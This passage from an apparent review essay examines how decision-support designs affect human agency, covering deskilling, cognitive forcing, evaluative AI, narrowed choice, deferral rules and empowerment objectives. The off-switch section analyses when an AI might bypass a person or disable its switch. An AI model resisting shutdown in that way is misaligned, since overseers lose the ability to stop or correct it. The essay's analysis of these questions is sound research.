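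The warnings may have failed for either of two reasons. A writer who learns that the assistant was biased and keeps her new opinion may have thought it over and decided that she agrees, or she may be unable to tell how much of the opinion came from the assistant. She would give the same survey answer in either case. Researchers could learn more by recording her opinion beforehand, showing her how it had changed, and asking whether she stood by the change, both then and some weeks later. The experiments show that an assistant can change a writer's opinion without her noticing, but an opinion about standardised testing may be far from anyone's deepest commitments.

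The number of people who use the same assistant also matters. A child-welfare worker's colleagues may influence her in different directions, but an assistant that the whole office uses to draft reports may push them all the same way. Similarly, Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both writing studies, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, though the experiments did not measure votes.

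An assistant can also push people in a direction that many would welcome. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. If unnoticed influence is objectionable because it makes values inauthentic, the objection applies to both kinds of recommendation.

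### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills, such as mental arithmetic, stop mattering once a machine does the job well. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues, who include Buijsman, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into checking that she has seen the whole bowel lining, or into deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

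This is reasonable, but doctors may not use the attention they save well. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a study by Troya and others in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the image and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching.

A system might also teach people to manage without it. In the MIT experiment, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake items alone afterwards (r = 0.29), though they did slightly worse during the conversation. The researchers tested many such correlations and did not assign the questions at random. Guiding questions were also correlated with better results before people used the chatbot (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues see this as a possible sign of learning from earlier sessions,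 but the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to keep the improvement they made with the software, but did not find that they did.

Losing a skill matters more when a person needs it to check the system. A doctor can inspect a spot the software has flagged, but she will notice a polyp it has missed only if she can find polyps herself. If her job is to catch what the software misses, she has to keep that skill, however good the software is on average.

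The head of the flood office needs to recognise when a predicted water level makes no sense, know what the census leaves out, and be able to run a rough evacuation from a paper map if the software fails, but she does not need to be able to work out routes for forty buses by hand. She also has to remember what the evacuation is for, or she will have no basis for questioning the midnight count.

A doctor's diagnostic skills will not help if she no longer trusts them. If she sees a mistake but assumes the computer knows better, she will let it stand. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and they treat this loss of confidence as itself a form of deskilling.

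Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and separately record how doctors perform with and without it. If a hospital recorded only its overall detection rate, good results with the software could hide a decline in unaided detection until the software failed.

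## Ways of designing support that leave the decision with the person

Regular practice without the software may preserve a doctor's skills. A hospital can also change what the software shows her and when. Many systems give a recommendation as soon as the case opens. Designers have tried delaying it, replacing it with evidence, adding warnings, and removing some of the options. They have also tried dividing the cases, or the work on each case, between the person and the system.

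### A recommendation with an explanation

The most familiar design shows the doctor an answer and some of the reasons for it. A sepsis alert might list a fast heart rate and falling blood pressure. The doctor then has to check whether the reasons make sense for this patient, and reject the answer if they don't.

Explanations have rarely helped people judge when to accept a system's answer. Buijsman and colleagues cite tests of popular explanation techniques in which people did not get better at accepting right answers, rejecting wrong ones, or predicting what the system would do with a new case. In the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, explanations were associated with good results only where people also learned which answers were right.

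One likely reason is that working through each explanation takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people seldom make that effort and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites research in which people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information.

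Reading an explanation closely may not be enough either, because explanations usually justify the recommendation. If the system suggests sepsis and the doctor suspects a drug reaction, the explanation may include reasons why a drug reaction is less likely, but not the evidence for one. Miller objects that this gives her little help in testing her own idea.

People may do better when they can check advice against something outside the system. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Readers can open a source and see whether it supports the answer, but a list of the features that most influenced a model gives them nothing similar to check.

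Better explanations might still help. Buijsman and colleagues blame current techniques rather than the idea of explanation, and Miller notes that the experiments on inattention mostly tested members of the public who had little to lose. A doctor treating a patient might read explanations more carefully.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think harder. Hospitals do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions with AI advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it.

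The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something that contained little. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
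|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, though on the meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It did not improve their results overall. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those would by itself have raised the total by nearly five points. The total rose by only one point, which implies that forcing also made people resist some good advice and do roughly five points worse on the meals the AI got right.

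The same can happen with experts. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice and then made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate. A hospital might still accept this drawback to get a record of each doctor's first judgement.

Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

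Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. The differences in trust, preference and mental demand were too small to rule out chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a broader trade-off, in which people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people would use on a busy day, since Prudence leaves them with more work.

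Miller calls the software equivalent of Prudence "evaluative AI". His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then look at the evidence for another diagnosis before making the decision herself.

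The design suits the way good experts seem to work. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Le and colleagues built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence:

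weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this option) ÷ P(feature | any other option) ]

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives bleeding a weight of about 1.1 in favour of the diagnosis. If itching occurs in 10% of these carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, the ratio is 1/4 and the weight is about −1.4. The two weights sum to about −0.3, which is slight evidence against the diagnosis. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent. If itching leads patients to scratch until they bleed, the sum misrepresents the combined evidence.

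In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and one of three kinds of support.

| What people saw | Agreed with the system when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the evidence behind it | 74% | 18% |
| Only the evidence behind the hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% |
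| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommendation was enough to make people agree with fewer wrong answers. But people who saw only the evidence behind the recommendation also missed many right answers, apparently because they could not tell which price the evidence was about and so ignored it. People who saw evidence on every price used it more, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. They took about 18 minutes to complete the whole task, no longer than the other groups.

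This result depends heavily on how often the system was wrong. It was wrong about six of the 12 houses, an error rate that few hospitals would accept. When the system was right, showing people all the evidence led to about 7 fewer right answers per 100 cases than giving them a recommendation. When the system was wrong, it led to at most 21 more per 100. The increase was probably smaller, since someone who rejects one wrong price may choose another. If people behaved the same way with a better system, the recommendation would produce more right answers whenever the system was right more than about 76% of the time.

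Replacing a recommendation with evidence also doesn't remove the system's influence. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the true price was high. The evidence comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, and when the prices start out equally likely, anyone can work out that recommendation by adding up the weights.

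Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when there is time to explore the options, and he expects it to demand more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, similarly presents it as better suited to experts in fields such as medicine and law than to routine work. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for images of skin lesions, and other researchers can use it.

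Later tests need to measure more than accuracy, because two designs could be equally accurate even if one led doctors to miss more sepsis and the other led them to treat more healthy patients. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that can detect this kind of difference. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present, using one of four kinds of AI support or none. The researchers measured how well participants could tell when the theme was present separately from how ready they were to say it was.

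### Warnings that a case is unusual

Software can leave the AI system's recommendation in place and warn the doctor when to doubt it. It compares each new patient with the data the system learned from and flags patients who are very different. AI systems are generally less reliable for these patients, so the doctor should check the recommendation more carefully before using it.

Buijsman and colleagues also suggest warnings about information the system cannot take into account. For NarxCare, the opioid tool, a second program could highlight prescriptions from vets, so the doctor would know to ask whether the painkillers were for a pet.

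Methods for detecting unusual cases already exist, but there is still no evidence that warning users about them helps. In the closest test so far, one group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and did not do clearly better than people who saw only the explanation. But low confidence is different from an unusual case, and an experiment of that size could have missed a modest benefit.

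Even a perfect detector of unusual cases would miss the system's mistakes about ordinary ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are unlike anyone in the training data, and the system is wrong about 20 of them. If it is also wrong about 95 of the other 950, the warnings cover only 20 of its 115 errors. For the other 95, the lack of a warning might make the doctor trust the system more. The hospital could set the detector to flag more patients, but the doctor may stop reading warnings that appear all day.

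### Narrowed choice

With all of these designs, the person can still choose any option, including a very bad one. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, took a different approach. Their system removes some options and makes the person choose from the rest. It is for tasks in which each decision affects the next, and it works like this:

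1. An AI scores every available action by how well it expects things to turn out in the long run.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It keeps the best action and any other whose score is within a set margin of the best, and removes the rest.
4. The person chooses one of the remaining actions. The situation changes, and the process starts again.

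Suppose an AI scores four actions 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0, and the person can choose any action within a set margin of the top score. A margin of 0.1 allows the first two actions, and a margin of 0.25 adds the third. A margin of 0 allows only the top-scoring action, while a margin of 1 allows all four.

To find the best margin, the designers try several and see how well people do with each. The system adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so a slight change in the margin changes average results only slightly. A search algorithm can then discard whole ranges of margins that give poor results and test the remaining ranges more closely.

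A margin of 0 gives the same results as the AI alone, and a margin of 1 gives the same results as the person alone. The best margin therefore does at least as well as either on average, as long as the designers can measure results well enough to find it. The person also never has to decide whether to trust the AI, a decision people often made badly in earlier experiments.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system in a game about a forest fire. Each of 1,600 participants played 10 rounds on a map of 100 squares, trying to save as much forest as possible. On every turn, they put out the fire in one burning square. Fire could spread from the other burning squares to neighbouring ones, especially those with many trees. Burning squares that the system had ruled out looked faded, and players could not select them.

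With the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI. The score drops by a point for each square that catches fire, so players presumably lost about 30% fewer squares than unaided players and about 2% fewer than the AI.

Most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI, which was far better at the game. The 2.31% gain matters more for complementarity because it suggests that the players also contributed something. But the researchers compared many margins and measured the gain with the best one, which may overstate a small gain. They also acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent real decisions.

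It is harder to say whether the players kept their agency. Straitouri and colleagues describe the margin as controlling "the level of human agency" and choose whichever level produces the best score. Their method would have left players with no choice if the AI had done best alone, because it preserves agency only where that improves the result.

A defender could reply that the players lost nothing they cared about. They wanted to save the forest, and the system removed moves that would probably have let more of it burn. Pilots accept a similar limit when a device stops them from engaging reverse thrust in the air. If agency is the capacity to deliberately shape what happens, players who saved more forest arguably had more of it.

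This reply works only if the person and the AI share an aim. The players and the AI had the same aim because the researchers had set the goal for both. In the flood city, the AI might score plans by the midnight count while the head of the office was thinking about a broken lift in a care home. The system could then remove the plan she had most reason to choose.

Rescaling could make this worse. When speed had 60% of the weight, Plan A scored 0.70 and Plan B scored 0.68. If the system rescaled just these two scores, they would become 1 and 0. It would then remove Plan B at almost any margin, even though the plans were nearly tied.

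Removing options seems compatible with a person's agency if those options are worse by her own standards and she can find out what the system removed and why. The faded squares showed players what the system had removed. Designers could also let the head of the office restore a plan if she recorded a reason. But she would then have to judge when to overrule the AI, and designers could no longer guarantee that she and the AI together would do at least as well as the AI alone.

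### Rules that decide who handles a case

A deferral rule assigns each case either to the person or to the system. The person sees only the cases the rule sends her, and she decides those herself. A simple rule would send her a case if she was more likely than the system to get it right, by enough to justify the time she would spend on it.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, at least one of the doctor and the system was right about 90, so a perfect deferral rule would get 90 right, compared with 79 for the doctor taking advice. But a real rule has to predict who will be right from the information it has. If the flood software has no data on lifts, it has no basis for referring the care home's case to a human. There is also little evidence from experiments with people, since hardly any of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the work in advance.

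Deferral gives the doctor full control over the cases referred to her and none over the rest. She cannot correct a decision that never reaches her, so the people who write the rule for referring cases have much of the control.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, reverse the usual roles by treating humans as one source of help available to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A household robot, for example, may know how to clean a room but need to ask which objects are fragile.

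Asking for help takes people's time, but acting alone can lead to avoidable mistakes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore try to keep requests to a minimum while limiting what they call missed support:

missed-support error = P(agent acts alone | help would have improved the result)

If help would improve 100 of an agent's 1,000 tasks, and the designers set a 10% limit on how many of those 100 it may fail to ask about, the agent has to ask for help with at least 90 of them. It also has to ask about any other tasks it cannot tell apart from those 90.

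Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is for an agent to estimate the chance that help would improve the result, and to ask for help whenever that chance is above a threshold. This is different from asking whenever the agent is unsure. An agent may be very unsure of a diagnosis, but consulting a doctor won't improve it if she has no more information than the agent and no better way of using it.

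An agent that acts alone gets no evidence of whether help would have made a difference. The researchers' algorithm therefore asks for help in a small random share of the cases where help seems unnecessary, and uses the results to adjust its threshold for asking. They tested it on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. In the results they highlight, which used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the algorithm asked for help far less often than the model did when it made that decision itself, and missed useful help about as often or less often.

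How much say this gives people depends on what the designers count as an improvement. For tasks with a definite answer, Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting help as useful only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. This is sensible for arithmetic, but a doctor may want to be consulted before an agent changes her patient's treatment, even if she would have agreed with the change, and that consultation would not count as useful. For reliable sources of help, they also mention a looser standard, which counts any change to the agent's output. This would take more account of what the doctor wants, but consulting her when she agrees would still not count.

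### Checking the system's work or doing a separate task

Buijsman and colleagues think many problems begin when designers give a person the job of correcting an AI. Mistakes are hard to spot, and if they are also rare, people struggle to keep paying attention. In a study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants wrote it themselves. Buijsman and colleagues would rather give the person and the AI separate tasks.

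Buijsman and colleagues' main example is a 2023 breast-cancer screening study by Dembrower and colleagues. Two radiologists normally examine each set of images. In the new arrangement, one radiologist and an AI examined them independently, and a flag from either could lead to further tests. Buijsman and colleagues report that this was much more efficient and improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds.

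The radiologist worked without any contact with the AI, so it could not lead her to repeat its mistakes or to search less carefully when it found nothing. Because she examined the images as she always had, she also avoided the loss of practice that worried researchers in the colonoscopy studies.

A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only about 4 and find the other 96. If they miss the same 20, the AI adds nothing. A second reader can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, again independently, almost 10% will receive a flag from at least one of them.

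In this arrangement the radiologist makes her own judgement, but she has less control over the outcome than if she decided alone. If a flag from either the radiologist or the machine is enough to send a woman for tests, the radiologist cannot prevent a test she thinks is unnecessary. The arrangement also protects one radiologist's role by replacing the other radiologist with a machine.

Some tasks are hard to divide between a person and an AI system. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a coding assistant is most useful when it works on the same code as the programmer. For driving, they describe a compromise in which the car hints by nudging the steering wheel and changing the pressure in the accelerator pedal, but the driver still steers and controls the speed. Drivers with this kind of support did not become slower to react.

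### The designs compared

None of these designs helps the head of the flood office decide what the evacuation should aim for. Miller assessed evaluative AI and four other kinds of support, including recommendations with explanations and cognitive forcing, and concluded that none of the five helps people work out how the possible outcomes would affect those concerned. The table compares how much control people have over the options and the choice once someone has set the aim.

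| Design | Who frames the options | Who chooses | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with an explanation | The system, by putting one option first | The person | Reading the explanation | Many experiments, which mostly found little benefit from the explanation |
| Judgement before advice | The person at first, then the system | The person | An extra judgement, a click or a short wait | Good for less overreliance; no overall gain in the meal experiment |
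| Evidence for each option | The system may shorten the list; the person decides what to explore | The person | No extra time in the house-price test, but probably more effort | Moderate: one controlled test, with a system that was wrong half the time |
| Warning about an unusual case | The system, as with any recommendation | The person | Extra checking when a warning appears | Very little |
| Narrowed choice | The AI, by removing options | The person, from what remains | Probably small | One large experiment with a simple game |
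| Deferral rule | Whoever handles the case | The person or the system, depending on the case | Saves the person's time on cases the system handles | Few experiments with people |
| AI agent that asks for help | The agent | The agent, sometimes with human help | Interruptions whenever it asks | Early tests on four kinds of task |
| Independent tasks | The person and the system separately | A rule that combines their judgements | Saved work in breast screening | Promising in breast screening, less clear elsewhere |

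## Making human agency part of the objective

Those designs all leave the software's objective unchanged and alter what the person sees or may choose. Other researchers have changed the objective itself. Some build systems that start with uncertainty about what the person wants and are designed to learn it from her. Others build systems designed to increase how much she can do, whatever she wants. Both kinds still optimise, so they are a good test of whether optimisation has to reduce human agency.

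### Systems that are unsure of the aim

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoffs, but only the person knows what the payoffs depend on. The machine has to infer this from the person's actions.

In the flood city, the software might start with an uncertain weight for speed. On the earlier scores, Plan A comes first only if speed gets more than 57% of the weight. If the head of the office picks Plan B, the software can infer that she probably gives speed less than that, and use this estimate when it schedules the buses. Software with the weight fixed at 60% would not adjust it after her choice. The inference could be wrong, though, because she may have picked Plan B in response to a lift failure that the software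 has no data on. Her choice would then reveal little about how much weight she gives speed.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine of this kind would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or forbid it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action would achieve that.

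Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action only if it is good, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, minus any loss caused by asking. The robot should therefore ask if that loss is less than 4.

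Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

value of asking = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 4 minus the penalty for asking, which is better than acting at once if the penalty is below 2. If she errs 40% of the time, asking is worth 2 before the penalty, so the robot gains nothing over acting at once even if there is no penalty.

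Whether asking helps also depends on the robot's confidence. If it were 90% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 8 and asking would be worth 9 − 10e, so asking would help only if she erred less than 10% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, asking can help only if she makes fewer mistakes than the robot would by acting alone. A robot that is certain of its objective assigns no probability to being mistaken, so any chance that she will err is a reason to bypass her.

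Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. A robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. If it is certain what she wants, waiting is the best choice only if she is perfectly rational. Someone committed to optimisation can accept this argument against fixed objectives, because it depends only on which robot produces more value.

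The robot has less reason to defer when the person is less reliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They assume that adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this and another of their assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

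A machine made as unsure as possible, so that it always defers, cannot propose anything useful because it knows nothing about what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Flood software that was equally unsure about every street, for example, would have to ask about forty bus routes.

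The model also covers only a single decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work in which even a machine that shares the person's aims can resist being switched off because it has private information. For example, the flood software might have a gauge reading that the head of the office has not seen, and predict that she will reject a good plan without it. The obvious remedy is to show her the reading, if there is time.

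For human agency, the more serious difficulty is how the software can distinguish a mistake from a preference. When the head of the office rejects Plan A, she may care less about speed than the software assumed, or she may be tired and have misread the map, and her click is the same in either case. An error rate of 20% makes sense only if there is a fact about what she wants that is separate from what she chooses, and the software has to assume something about how the two are related.

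The user may also have no settled aim for the machine to discover. Comes argues that people form their aims as they work on a complex problem, but the basic assistance game assumes the person knows the payoffs from the start. The method can still handle a very large number of possible aims. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, an assistant for the building game Minecraft that worked with more than 10^400 possible goals. But someone building a house in a game probably has a clearer idea of what she wants than an official whose evacuation plan has just failed.

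### Measuring what a person can bring about

A machine could avoid guessing the person's aim by increasing her ability to pursue any aim. Researchers in machine learning measure this with empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

*A* is what the person does over the next few steps, and *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what she did. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much her actions determine what happens. "Max" means the calculation uses whichever mixture of actions makes this difference largest.

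When chance plays no part, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. A resident who can get to any of four shelters has 2 bits, one who can get to two has 1 bit, and one who is stuck in her flat has 0. Chance lowers the figure. If she can choose between two shelters but ends up at the wrong one 10% of the time, she has only about 0.53 bits. If the police send people to shelters at random, she has 0 bits, even though she might end up at either.

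*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to help people whose goals the machine does not know. In one illustration, a robot opens doors for someone. It gains nothing by opening a door too small for them to fit through, or a second door to a place they can already reach.

They first tested the method on a simulated person in a small grid, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. Some assistants tried to infer which square the person was heading for, while others simply increased her empowerment. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre of the grid.

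| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the assistant failed to infer the person's goal, it sometimes put a block on it. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clue about where she wanted to go, so neither of them moved again. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this deadlock but took longer. A system with a short, accurate list of what people might want does better to use it.

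Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's controls but could not see the flags. Empowerment would have taken too long to calculate, so the researchers instead rewarded the copilot for how widely the craft's position varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the extra reward. They also gave it higher ratings for control (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

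When the researchers set the reward too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A steady craft high above the ground can still go almost anywhere, but the player wanted to land, which meant giving up nearly all of those possibilities.

### Assistants trained to empower people

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings, such as the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They replaced the maximum in the formula with what people actually do, and called the result effective empowerment. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, increasing effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that every state is reachable. Goals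 in a flood are not spread evenly, because almost everyone wants to stay out of the river.

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it would rate a decisive official as less empowered than an indecisive one, even if both could choose any of the same four plans. If each plan leads to a different outcome, an official who picks all four equally often in the same situation has an effective empowerment of 2 bits, while one who always picks the same plan for good reasons has none.

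Some of the same researchers have since applied the idea to writing computer code. Coding assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, as follows:

1. Take a program that a person wrote and cut it off at a random point.
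2. Use a language model to estimate how likely each piece of the remaining code was.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and no more.

If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the combined probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and then to about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write two pieces and leave the third to the programmer. The reasoning is that people have little influence over the future while they type what anyone would have typed, so the assistant should get them quickly to the next real choice.

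In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. These results are encouraging for such a simple method, and they show that designers can train a system to stop before a decision. But people may also like short, safe suggestions because they are less annoying, and the study does not show that participants had more influence over what mattered in their programs.

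Predictable code can still be important. A programmer building the flood software might begin a function that ranks evacuation plans. If most such functions sort by travel time, the language model can easily predict that line, and the assistant will write it for her. Nobody would then have considered how to rank the plans, which is the most contestable decision in the program.

### Helping one person can disempower another

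An assistant that gives one person more influence may take it from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. The two simulated people walked towards their own goals while the assistant moved boxes that could block them. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

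| What the assistant could do | When it increased the user's empowerment | When it pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any fall, however small. If the researchers applied it as stated, an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, so most of these figures are not evidence of a general tendency to harm. The 96% figure is such evidence, and it comes from a case where the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, apparently because her movements made it harder to work out where the user was going.

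The assistant that increased empowerment froze the bystander less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its calculation, which already assumed she would move at random and so left little reason to stop her, rather than to any concern for her. Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. When a box trapped her in a corner where the user never needed to go, the assistant left the box there.

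The researchers also tried adding the two people's empowerment together, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the method does not determine how much each person should count. The flood council faced a similar question when it had to weigh speed against access.

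These simulated worlds are tiny, and the bystander never adapts or complains. The distinction still matters for decision support, where the user usually makes the decision but other people have the most at stake. Software that maximised the options of the head of the flood office might keep every bus uncommitted for as long as possible. She could still send the buses anywhere, but residents would be waiting at home without knowing whether one would come.

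### Choosing support that helps people learn

Competence is another part of agency that designers can put into an objective. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to choose what kind of help to give in each case. It could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. They scored each choice as follows:

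reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

With λ at 0, the software optimises only today's answer, and with λ at 1, only what the person can do unaided afterwards. The choice of λ can therefore change which kind of support scores higher. Suppose recommendations bring doctors to 80% accuracy today but leave them at 60% unaided next month, while explanations alone bring them to 70% both times. The two score equally when λ is 0.5. A hospital that set λ higher would choose explanations, accepting ten more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients today to have more skilful doctors later.

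In the experiments, people chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. The software learned from 142 participants, and the researchers then tested it on 316 people and again on 964. They trained separate versions for people who enjoy demanding thinking and people who don't.

In both experiments, participants did better with the versions trained for accuracy than with a recommendation and explanation every time. In each experiment, one of the two groups also beat the AI alone, by 75% to 71% and by 77% to 73%. However, the software was told in each case whether the AI's recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and it often withheld help when the recommendation was wrong. A real system would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, so these gains are closer to an upper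 limit than a forecast.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people who don't enjoy demanding thinking did better on later unaided questions with the version trained for learning than with the one trained for accuracy, but no better than people who got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second experiment, no version clearly helped people learn more than the others. The researchers suggest that this experiment left less time for learning, and that the explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh one need against another. Half the participants in the second experiment finished within about 14 minutes, so we can't learn much from either result about skills that take years to build.

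The experiments also suggest that thinking harder may not always stop people from following bad advice. In the second experiment, participants who don't enjoy demanding thinking learned somewhat more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. They may have thought about the explanations and found the misleading ones convincing. A hospital that measured agency only by unaided skill could miss this increase in accepted mistakes.

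### Agency as another proxy

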